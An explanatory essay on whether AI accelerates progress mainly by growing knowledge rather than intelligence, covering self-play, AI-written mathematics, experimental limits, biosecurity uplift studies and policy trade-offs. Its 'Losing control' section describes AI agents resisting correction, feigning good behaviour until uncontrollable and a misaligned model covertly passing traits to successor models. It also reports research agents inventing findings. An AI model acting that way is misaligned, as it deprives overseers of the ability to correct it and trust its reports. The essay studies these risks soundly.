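After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After a longer run of 40 days, its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without search. The program that beat the European champion in 2015 had a rating of 3,144 with search. The knowledge stored in the later network during training almost made up for the lack of search during a game. AlphaZero used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after about four hours.

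Knowledge from such a loop can also reach people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The players made better decisions and tried more new moves after superhuman programs appeared. Their brains had not changed, so this is a small case of growth in A.

Games suit the loop unusually well, because a computer can play one in seconds and every game has a clear result. Cotton-Barratt thought the language models of early 2025 were only on the edge of completing the loop. They could produce training material for other models, but little new knowledge that was valuable by the standards of human civilisation. They had too many possible directions to explore and no clear signal of success.

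Where such a signal exists, language models can complete the loop without retraining. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) let models keep notes from one problem to the next. In the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o solved about 10% of the puzzles without notes and 99% after it had saved a short program that tries the possible combinations. That program is useless for almost every other task.

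Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) does something similar with harder problems. It stores computer programs in a database, uses language models to propose changes to the best ones, and uses an automatic test to select which changes to keep. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also improved scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

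Cotton-Barratt considers it quite plausible that this loop could produce *transformative AI*, which usually means AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, without strongly superhuman fluid intelligence. Many AI systems would work things out, and later systems would start from the results. History gives this claim some support, since humans industrialised with much the same brains they had as foragers. AlphaGo Zero, which is weaker evidence, shows that a loop can go far beyond human knowledge, but only in a game where nothing outside the computer matters.

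### What copying changes

Each new doctor needs about ten years of training, but a company can copy a trained AI model in minutes. Copying removes most of the burden of knowledge, the growing time that researchers spend learning what others know, because developers train the model once and every copy has the same knowledge.

Copies can also pool their experience. A doctor who sees 3,000 patients a year for 40 years will see about one case of a condition that affects one patient in 100,000. Ten thousand copies of an AI doctor, each seeing 3,000 patients a year, would together see about 300 cases a year, and every copy could use all of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argued in 2023 that people exchange knowledge through sentences that carry perhaps a hundred bits each, while identical networks can directly exchange changes to billions of parameters.

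Pooling knowledge across many copies of an AI system is hard. If 10,000 copies each write one page of notes a day, they produce 3.65 million pages a year, far too many for a copy to read before each task, so it has to search them and may miss the page it needs. Training the lessons into the model avoids the search, but new training can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Another obstacle is that a fact learned for one kind of task often fails to appear in another, as Elhelo and colleagues found.

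Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model presumably share errors even more often. A thousand copies may therefore explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would, which would mean a low value for λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work.

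The idea production function gives a rough estimate of how many copies a transition would take. Suppose knowledge grows by 2% a year and a transition requires 20%. Reaching that rate takes ten times as many researchers of the same ability if λ is 1, and a hundred times as many if λ is 0.5. The number of researchers must then keep rising to hold growth at 20%, because discovery gets harder as knowledge accumulates. If β is three times λ, as it would be if research effort had historically grown three times as fast as knowledge, the number must rise by 73% a year, doubling about every 15 months.

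No human population could grow that fast, but a population of AI systems might for a time, since companies have recently added computing power at least as quickly. The AI population could keep up that pace only if the extra economic growth paid for the extra chips and electricity, or if the systems found ways to run more copies on the same chips, which is the feedback through AI research discussed above. A comment under *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, argues that the number of AI systems matters more than superhuman ability. AI systems could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people even if they never become that much more intelligent.

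### Earlier versions of the idea

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate human experts, proposed in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991) that a program performs complex tasks well mainly because it knows a great deal about the world. They expected that past some threshold, a program like Lenat's Cyc would know enough to understand ordinary text, and would learn faster by reading than from human teachers. Once it had read what people knew, it would have to make its own discoveries to learn more.

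The threshold exists because reading requires knowledge. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of the sentence "the box was in the pen", from a story about a child who finds a lost toy box. A reader must know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to realise that this pen is a small enclosure for children. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected knowledge to make learning so much easier that progress would speed up at the threshold.

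Cyc never passed the threshold. In the almost four decades before Lenat's death in 2023, his staff spent more than a thousand person-years entering tens of millions of facts and rules. The program found some commercial uses, but people still had to supply most of its knowledge. Language models learned from text by predicting the next word, without any hand-written facts. Their success suggests that Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that broad knowledge is valuable and that reading is a fast way to learn, but wrong about what a program needs before it can learn by reading.

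Bostrom described a more sudden version in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI might reach roughly human ability before it had read much of what people have written. This would leave a *content overhang*, a large store of existing knowledge that the AI could absorb very quickly. Its abilities would then jump even if its basic design was hard to improve.

Thorstad agrees that larger collections of data improve AI systems, but sees no reason to think that absorbing even the entire Library of Congress would suddenly produce a superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the library's contents and has made only limited progress with them.

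This is a good reply to the claim that reading alone would take an AI far beyond everything people know, but it has less bearing on the value of having all that knowledge in one mind. Someone who read a book a week for 70 years would finish about 3,600 books, and the Library of Congress has about 25 million. Facts that would be useful together can sit in different parts of such a collection without anyone connecting them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers, had unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

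An episode at OpenAI illustrates both the value and the limits of absorbed knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, staff claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had actually found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems. Thorstad would say that humanity already had these answers.

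Bostrom's scenario has become less likely in its original form, because developers trained language models on most of the public web long before the models could reason as well as people, so the gain from reading came over several years. Some overhang may remain in company records, laboratory notebooks, or unnoticed connections between papers. Using it up would raise A once, as the imaginary library from the future would. After that, growth would depend on new discoveries.

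In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is misleading to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, and a shopper can use it without knowing any of them. A language model similarly summarises a vast amount of human writing, and on this view it makes little sense to ask how intelligent it is.

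Printing shows that such a technology can have large effects, but slowly. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) found that European cities with printing presses by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without them, but the Industrial Revolution came some 300 years after Gutenberg. Farrell and colleagues' account fits a model that rearranges what people wrote, but it doesn't fit AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. An AI system that tests its own ideas and keeps the ones that work adds to the knowledge stock as well as distributing it, and by the definitions used here belongs in L.

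### Do AI agents build on one another's work?

Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor (2025) tested this directly in *AgentRxiv*. They gave teams of AI agents a shared server for research papers, like the ones human scientists use. The agents looked for better ways to prompt a small language model to solve competition mathematics, and wrote a paper after each attempt. The model initially solved 70.2% of 500 test problems. The agents found a method that raised this to 78.2% when they had access to earlier papers, but got stuck at about 74% without access.

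When three teams worked at the same time and read each other's papers, their best method solved 79.8% of the 500 problems, only eight more problems than a single team managed. That difference could be due to luck or to the three teams running many more experiments. The larger gap between agents with and without access to earlier papers is better evidence that agents can accumulate knowledge. But the agents chose among many methods by their scores on one test, which tends to exaggerate the best result. Schmidgall and Moor also warn that the agents sometimes invented findings.

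A group of AI systems can do better when its members don't share everything with everyone. In a 2024 experiment, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones. Groups whose members shared information with changing partners did better than groups in which everyone shared everything. Studies of human groups have found the same pattern. Agents that all see the same discoveries tend to pursue the same next step, while partly separate groups try different ones.

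Unlike these tasks, most research does not come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest a difficulty for the loop. If agents cannot tell sound results from unsound ones, they will store both, and later agents will build on both.

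### AI-written mathematics

Mathematics should suit the loop better than most subjects, because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

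The release partly reflects greater ability, because the model was better at mathematics than its predecessors. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The release therefore also shows how much a system can produce at one level of ability when a company runs it on thousands of problems.

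Checking has not kept up. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

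By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the remaining proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. It is unclear who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

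Earlier in 2026, the checking was more thorough because there was less to check. In May, an OpenAI model solved a problem Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, all came with Lean proofs. The computation needed to find them would have cost customers only about $2,000. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the start-up Axiom also pairs its AI-written proofs with Lean versions, and that peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of them.

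At the scale of the October release, human checking becomes the slowest step. A specialist who spent only a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read all 722. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to follow the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it outright.

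Lean removes much of this work, but somebody still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

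A more serious dispute concerns Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is one part of another famous problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the result is a weak form of existence that the official problem statement explicitly excludes. Lean can confirm that every step of such a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one mathematicians wanted.

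AI can also help with the reading. According to the same post, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of the Yang-Mills proof within hours of the code's release. If agents can check and explain results reliably, proofs that no person has read could still be useful to other machines, and the loop could continue without human readers. But errors could spread the same way. If each result in a chain has a 99% chance of being right given the ones before it, a chain of 100 results has a 37% chance of containing no mistake.

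### Experiments, practical skills and adoption

Outside mathematics, checking usually means observing the world. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no amount of reading and thinking could reveal how cells age, because the existing literature does not contain the answer. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and someone has to test whether the omission matters.

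Moderna, for example, settled on the design of its Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, on 18 December, so faster thinking at the design stage could have saved at most two days.

But experiments can sometimes be made faster. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial took about three months to show that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators, because so many hospitals took part. AI systems could also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing better ones. If researchers need ten five-year trials in a row to find a treatment, the search takes 50 years. If better choices reduce the number to three, it takes 15.

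Stored results can sometimes replace new experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over half a century, often with months of work on a single protein. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. This weakens Kelly's argument where good data already exist, but AlphaFold could not have been trained without the earlier experiments.

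Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found that none succeeded using published instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. An AI system trained on text would lack the same knowledge. Copying could make this knowledge easier to spread, though, because a machine stores its practised skills in its parameters. Once one robot has learned to align a laser, its owner can copy the skill to identical robots, which nobody can do with a human technician. The first robot still has to practise, and a copied skill may fail on equipment that differs slightly.

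New knowledge changes a civilisation's capabilities only when people use it, which often requires them to reorganise their work. American factories could buy electric power from the early 1880s, but it drove only about 5% of their machinery in 1900, and the share didn't reach half until around 1920. Much of the benefit came only after owners replaced buildings designed around a central steam engine. AI software spreads faster because it doesn't require new factories, but companies still have to decide what to trust it with and who is responsible when it fails.

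Programming is a good place to look for these delays, since AI tools are widely used there and software costs almost nothing to distribute. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise. If both figures applied to the same projects, and the other work on a release went no faster, then writing code would have been about 36% of the work. Testing, design and coordination could make up much of the remainder. Users' time may be a further limit, since downloads stayed flat and people have no more time to try new software than before.

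## Do the dangers differ when knowledge grows rather than intelligence?

The need for experiments and practical training slows down harmful discoveries as well as useful ones. But growing knowledge can be dangerous even if every machine does what its owner wants, because some owners may want to do harm. Growing intelligence adds the danger that machines will pursue their own aims and people will be unable to stop them. The two dangers also differ in how fast they arrive, whether anyone can undo them and who ends up with power.

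### Discoveries that make destruction easy

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

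Bostrom's main example is an easier nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. Any science student could eventually have destroyed a city, and some people would have done so for revenge, for ransom or out of curiosity.

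The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, and cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

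The danger of a discovery depends heavily on how many people can use it. Suppose one person in ten million would cause mass death if they could. If only 10,000 specialists have the means, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one of them is willing. If 100 million people have the means, about ten of them are willing. Other discoveries could be catastrophic without a lone attacker. A weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, or a profitable industrial process might do terrible damage that no single user had a reason to prevent.

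None of this requires minds to become more intelligent, so the hypothesis applies even if only knowledge grows. Faster discovery makes the danger arrive sooner. If one discovery in 10,000 were a black ball and people made 100 discoveries a year, they would draw a black ball after about a century on average. At ten times the pace, they would draw one after about ten years, having made the same number of discoveries but with much less time to prepare.

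The scientist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), applies this argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. He considers deep understanding of nature dangerous in itself. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. He argues that an AI that is good at finding useful truths will likewise find dangerous ones. Nielsen is most concerned with the power that such discoveries confer, whether people or machines use it. He accepts that this worry applies to scientific ingenuity in general, but he expects AI to discover quickly what might otherwise have taken centuries.

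### Can people take knowledge back?

Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." In his story, Szilard tries to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, but telling them why spreads the secret further. If the government banned nuclear physics, students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The real history was similar. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and without its spies it would probably have needed only another year or two.

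Practical skill is easier to lose than a written result. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that designers learn from one another, so the world could partly uninvent the weapons by letting a generation of designers retire without successors. The United States lost similar knowledge by accident. When engineers needed more Fogbank, a secret warhead material, few records existed and most of the people who had made it were gone. The engineers eventually made it again, but it took years.

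AI could remove this safeguard, because machine skills can be copied. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies or rely on the safeguards it built in. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

### Does access to knowledge give people the ability to use it?

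By early 2025, AI systems had more textbook knowledge of biology than most specialists. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AI also helps beginners with biology tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

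Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type commonly used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. They randomly assigned participants to a group that could use leading language models, with the companies' safety filters switched off, or a group that had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

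Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. It may have helped with some parts of the work. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

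So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and complete the whole project. But the models date from mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what later models can do.

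One explanation for the result is that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, which text conveys badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join before starting laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original count. Those 29 may have been more capable than the other participants, in which case the comparison overstates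 the effect of the bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the advice.

Beginners may also struggle to get help that a model could give. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, beginners using AI scored 28% on a test of practical virology, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%.

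As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest evidence comes from *ABC-Bench* (2026), in which a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The model needed error messages to fix its code, but the robot then joined the DNA correctly in all three attempts. Three runs of one routine procedure are little evidence, and somebody still had to own the robot and set it up, but a machine that does the handling makes a person's lack of practice less of an obstacle.

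Forecasters expect a human-caused outbreak to become more likely if AI makes beginners more successful at lab work, though less than proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold increase in beginners' success in a future trial with a doubling of that likelihood.

In 2025, access to written knowledge gave beginners only a modest advantage in the laboratory, partly because AI models gave them wrong answers. More capable models make such mistakes less often, so growing intelligence can make existing knowledge more dangerous without adding to it.

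### Losing control of more intelligent systems

A manual for making a weapon has no effect until somebody uses it, but an AI agent can act by itself. Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so an agent whose goals differ even slightly from its owner's may have a reason to acquire resources and resist correction. The owner can often correct such an agent while it is less capable than people. A more capable agent might foresee this and behave well until nobody could correct it.

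Sceptics answer that nobody has to build machines with aims of their own, and that people could always turn them off. Nielsen replies that independent agents are profitable and that societies find it hard to switch off systems they depend on. He adds that people have already given machines extreme powers. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Jebari and Lundborg, who expect a slow transition, think human organisations could keep control.

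Speed matters to this dispute because control depends on noticing problems in time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives several reasons why AI that improves AI might be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research, careful decisions inside companies or society's ability to respond. AI might do much of the safety research too, but legislatures and regulators would still take months or years to act. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

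A single misaligned system could also deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. An experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) suggests how hard this could be to detect. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The preference transferred only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, but a company's successive models may well be that similar.

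Ord's remaining reason is that faster progress widens the gap between the leader and its rivals. If AI capability triples every year, a company six months ahead has systems about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If capability grows thirtyfold a year, the same lead makes them about 5.5 times as capable. The leader could then win everything, or lose control of a system that no one else's systems could restrain.

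Unlike the danger from intelligence, the danger from knowledge usually grows as more people learn how to do something. But knowledge can also concentrate power when one group has it and another does not. Bostrom suggests that European inventions for crossing oceans and projecting force were in effect a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

The two dangers also differ in how long people have to correct a mistake. A developer can delete a flawed model if it has not escaped, spread or become too useful to give up. Once any of these happens, the loss of control may be permanent. People can't undo a dangerous discovery, but they may be able to make it less dangerous later, for example with a vaccine, as long as the laws and institutions they need still work.

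### Secrecy and access

The most direct response to hazardous knowledge is not to publish it. In 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. This may have slowed German physicists, who had wrongly judged graphite unsuitable. But silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

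Secrecy also fails if one group breaks it. Suppose 20 laboratories make the same dangerous discovery and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 64%. Bostrom and others call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Openness about the danger has sometimes worked better. Biologists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. As Nielsen recounts, many of the scientists involved explained the risk in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. It helped that nobody was close to making one, because a warning about something people could already make would also advertise it.

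Another option is to leave the findings public and restrict the equipment. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own machines. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

Bostrom's most controversial suggestion is that general protection against black balls that anyone could use would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises this approach. A reader defends Bostrom in a comment under the essay, pointing out that he thinks such surveillance is necessary only if a single malicious person could kill billions, and that he also discusses its drawbacks. The main drawback is that a government able to watch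 everyone could itself be catastrophic and would be very hard to remove.

The findings of automated research raise similar choices. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that kill bacteria. Of the nearly 300 designs they synthesised, 16 worked (Ozkan, 2026, *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*). Such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics cannot. But Brian Hie, one of the researchers, said that the same kind of tool could create new toxins (SFist, 2026, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*). SFist also reports warnings from scientists that tighter restrictions on AI could hold back the search for new drugs.

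One compromise is to give vetted researchers more access than the public. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Google DeepMind plans to offer the lab "trusted access" to its models. The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard will be enough, and recommends combining restricted access with ingredient screening, misuse detection and deterrence.

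Restricting access to a discovery reduces the number of people who could misuse it but gives more power to those who control it. Restriction may be worthwhile if the main danger is that too many people can make a weapon, but it increases the danger that one company gets far ahead of everyone else.

### Protective knowledge first

Nielsen prefers to speed up protective technologies and better institutions relative to dangerous technologies, an approach called *differential technological development*. Against engineered viruses, this could mean better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks. This approach avoids slowing all discovery, which would do serious harm because ignorance can also kill. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers expected a six-megaton explosion but got fifteen megatons, because they had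 wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout killed people who would have lived if the designers had understood lithium better.

Protective and dangerous knowledge overlap. For example, research on how a vaccine protects people also gives clues about how a virus could evade that protection. A commenter on a forum copy of *ASI existential risk* writes that imperfect defences only delay the danger, and that a superintelligence with the right goals could provide a stable solution.

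Nielsen doubts that it would be stable, because other people would build systems with other goals unless one well-behaved system, or its owner, came to dominate everyone else. He also thinks that research on controlling AI can increase the danger by making AI easier to sell. His example is training models on human ratings, which made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed and helped start a race between companies. He admits that he sees no complete path by which his own approach would work. Buying time is still worth something, as long as people use it to improve their defences and institutions.

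### Slowing down AI research

Ord's options for self-improving AI include close monitoring, keeping people in control, limits on monthly capability gains, compulsory pauses at certain levels and bans on particular methods. A monthly limit would need an agreed measure of capability, and developers would have a reason to choose one that understates their gains.

Slowing down also delays the benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so if faster research would have prevented 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Nora Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), argued that a pause could increase the risk, because companies would keep accumulating better chips and could make a sudden leap when the pause ended, research would move to less careful countries, and safety researchers would have only outdated models to study. The first objection is weaker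 if a pause also limits chip accumulation.

Even a successful limit on intelligence would leave much of the danger from knowledge. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came mostly from one fixed procedure, and a model of fixed ability might similarly make hazardous discoveries in biology if enough copies ran for long enough. Preventing that would require limits on how people use AI as well as on how fast it improves.

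### Weighing growth against catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long society should use AI to grow if it raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year it is used. Another year of growth is worth a tenth of a year's consumption to each person but carries a 1% chance of death, so it is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is now worth about six years' consumption.

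In Jones's model, how long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, society should continue for 40 years, with a 55-fold rise in consumption and a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption about 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones finds that people should accept much greater risks if AI also makes them live longer, because the gain and the loss are then both in years of life. The extinction figures assume a risk of 1% a year, and nobody has measured the real risk.

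Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024) view speed more favourably in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They point out that faster growth shortens the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the yearly risk rises and then falls as technology improves, so faster growth usually lowers the total risk. They acknowledge that faster growth can fail to lower it if policy is bad enough or if the acceleration itself creates enough risk.

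Whether faster growth helps therefore depends on what determines the risk. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe when knowledge grows at 2% and at 20% a year, under three invented assumptions.

| Assumption | 2% growth | 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of 0.2% a year until knowledge has doubled three times | 19% | 2% |
| A risk of 5% with each of three doublings | 14% | 14% |
| A discovery that people would make in year 60 at the old pace brings a risk of 0.5% a year until a safeguard is ready in year 50 | 0% | 20% |

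The first row illustrates Aschenbrenner and Trammell's point about time. The second row resembles Bostrom's urn, where each draw carries a risk and the pace changes only when the harm occurs. The last row matches Ord's concern, because at the faster pace the discovery arrives in year 6 but the safeguard arrives no sooner. Faster research might bring a vaccine sooner, but probably not a treaty or a competent regulator.
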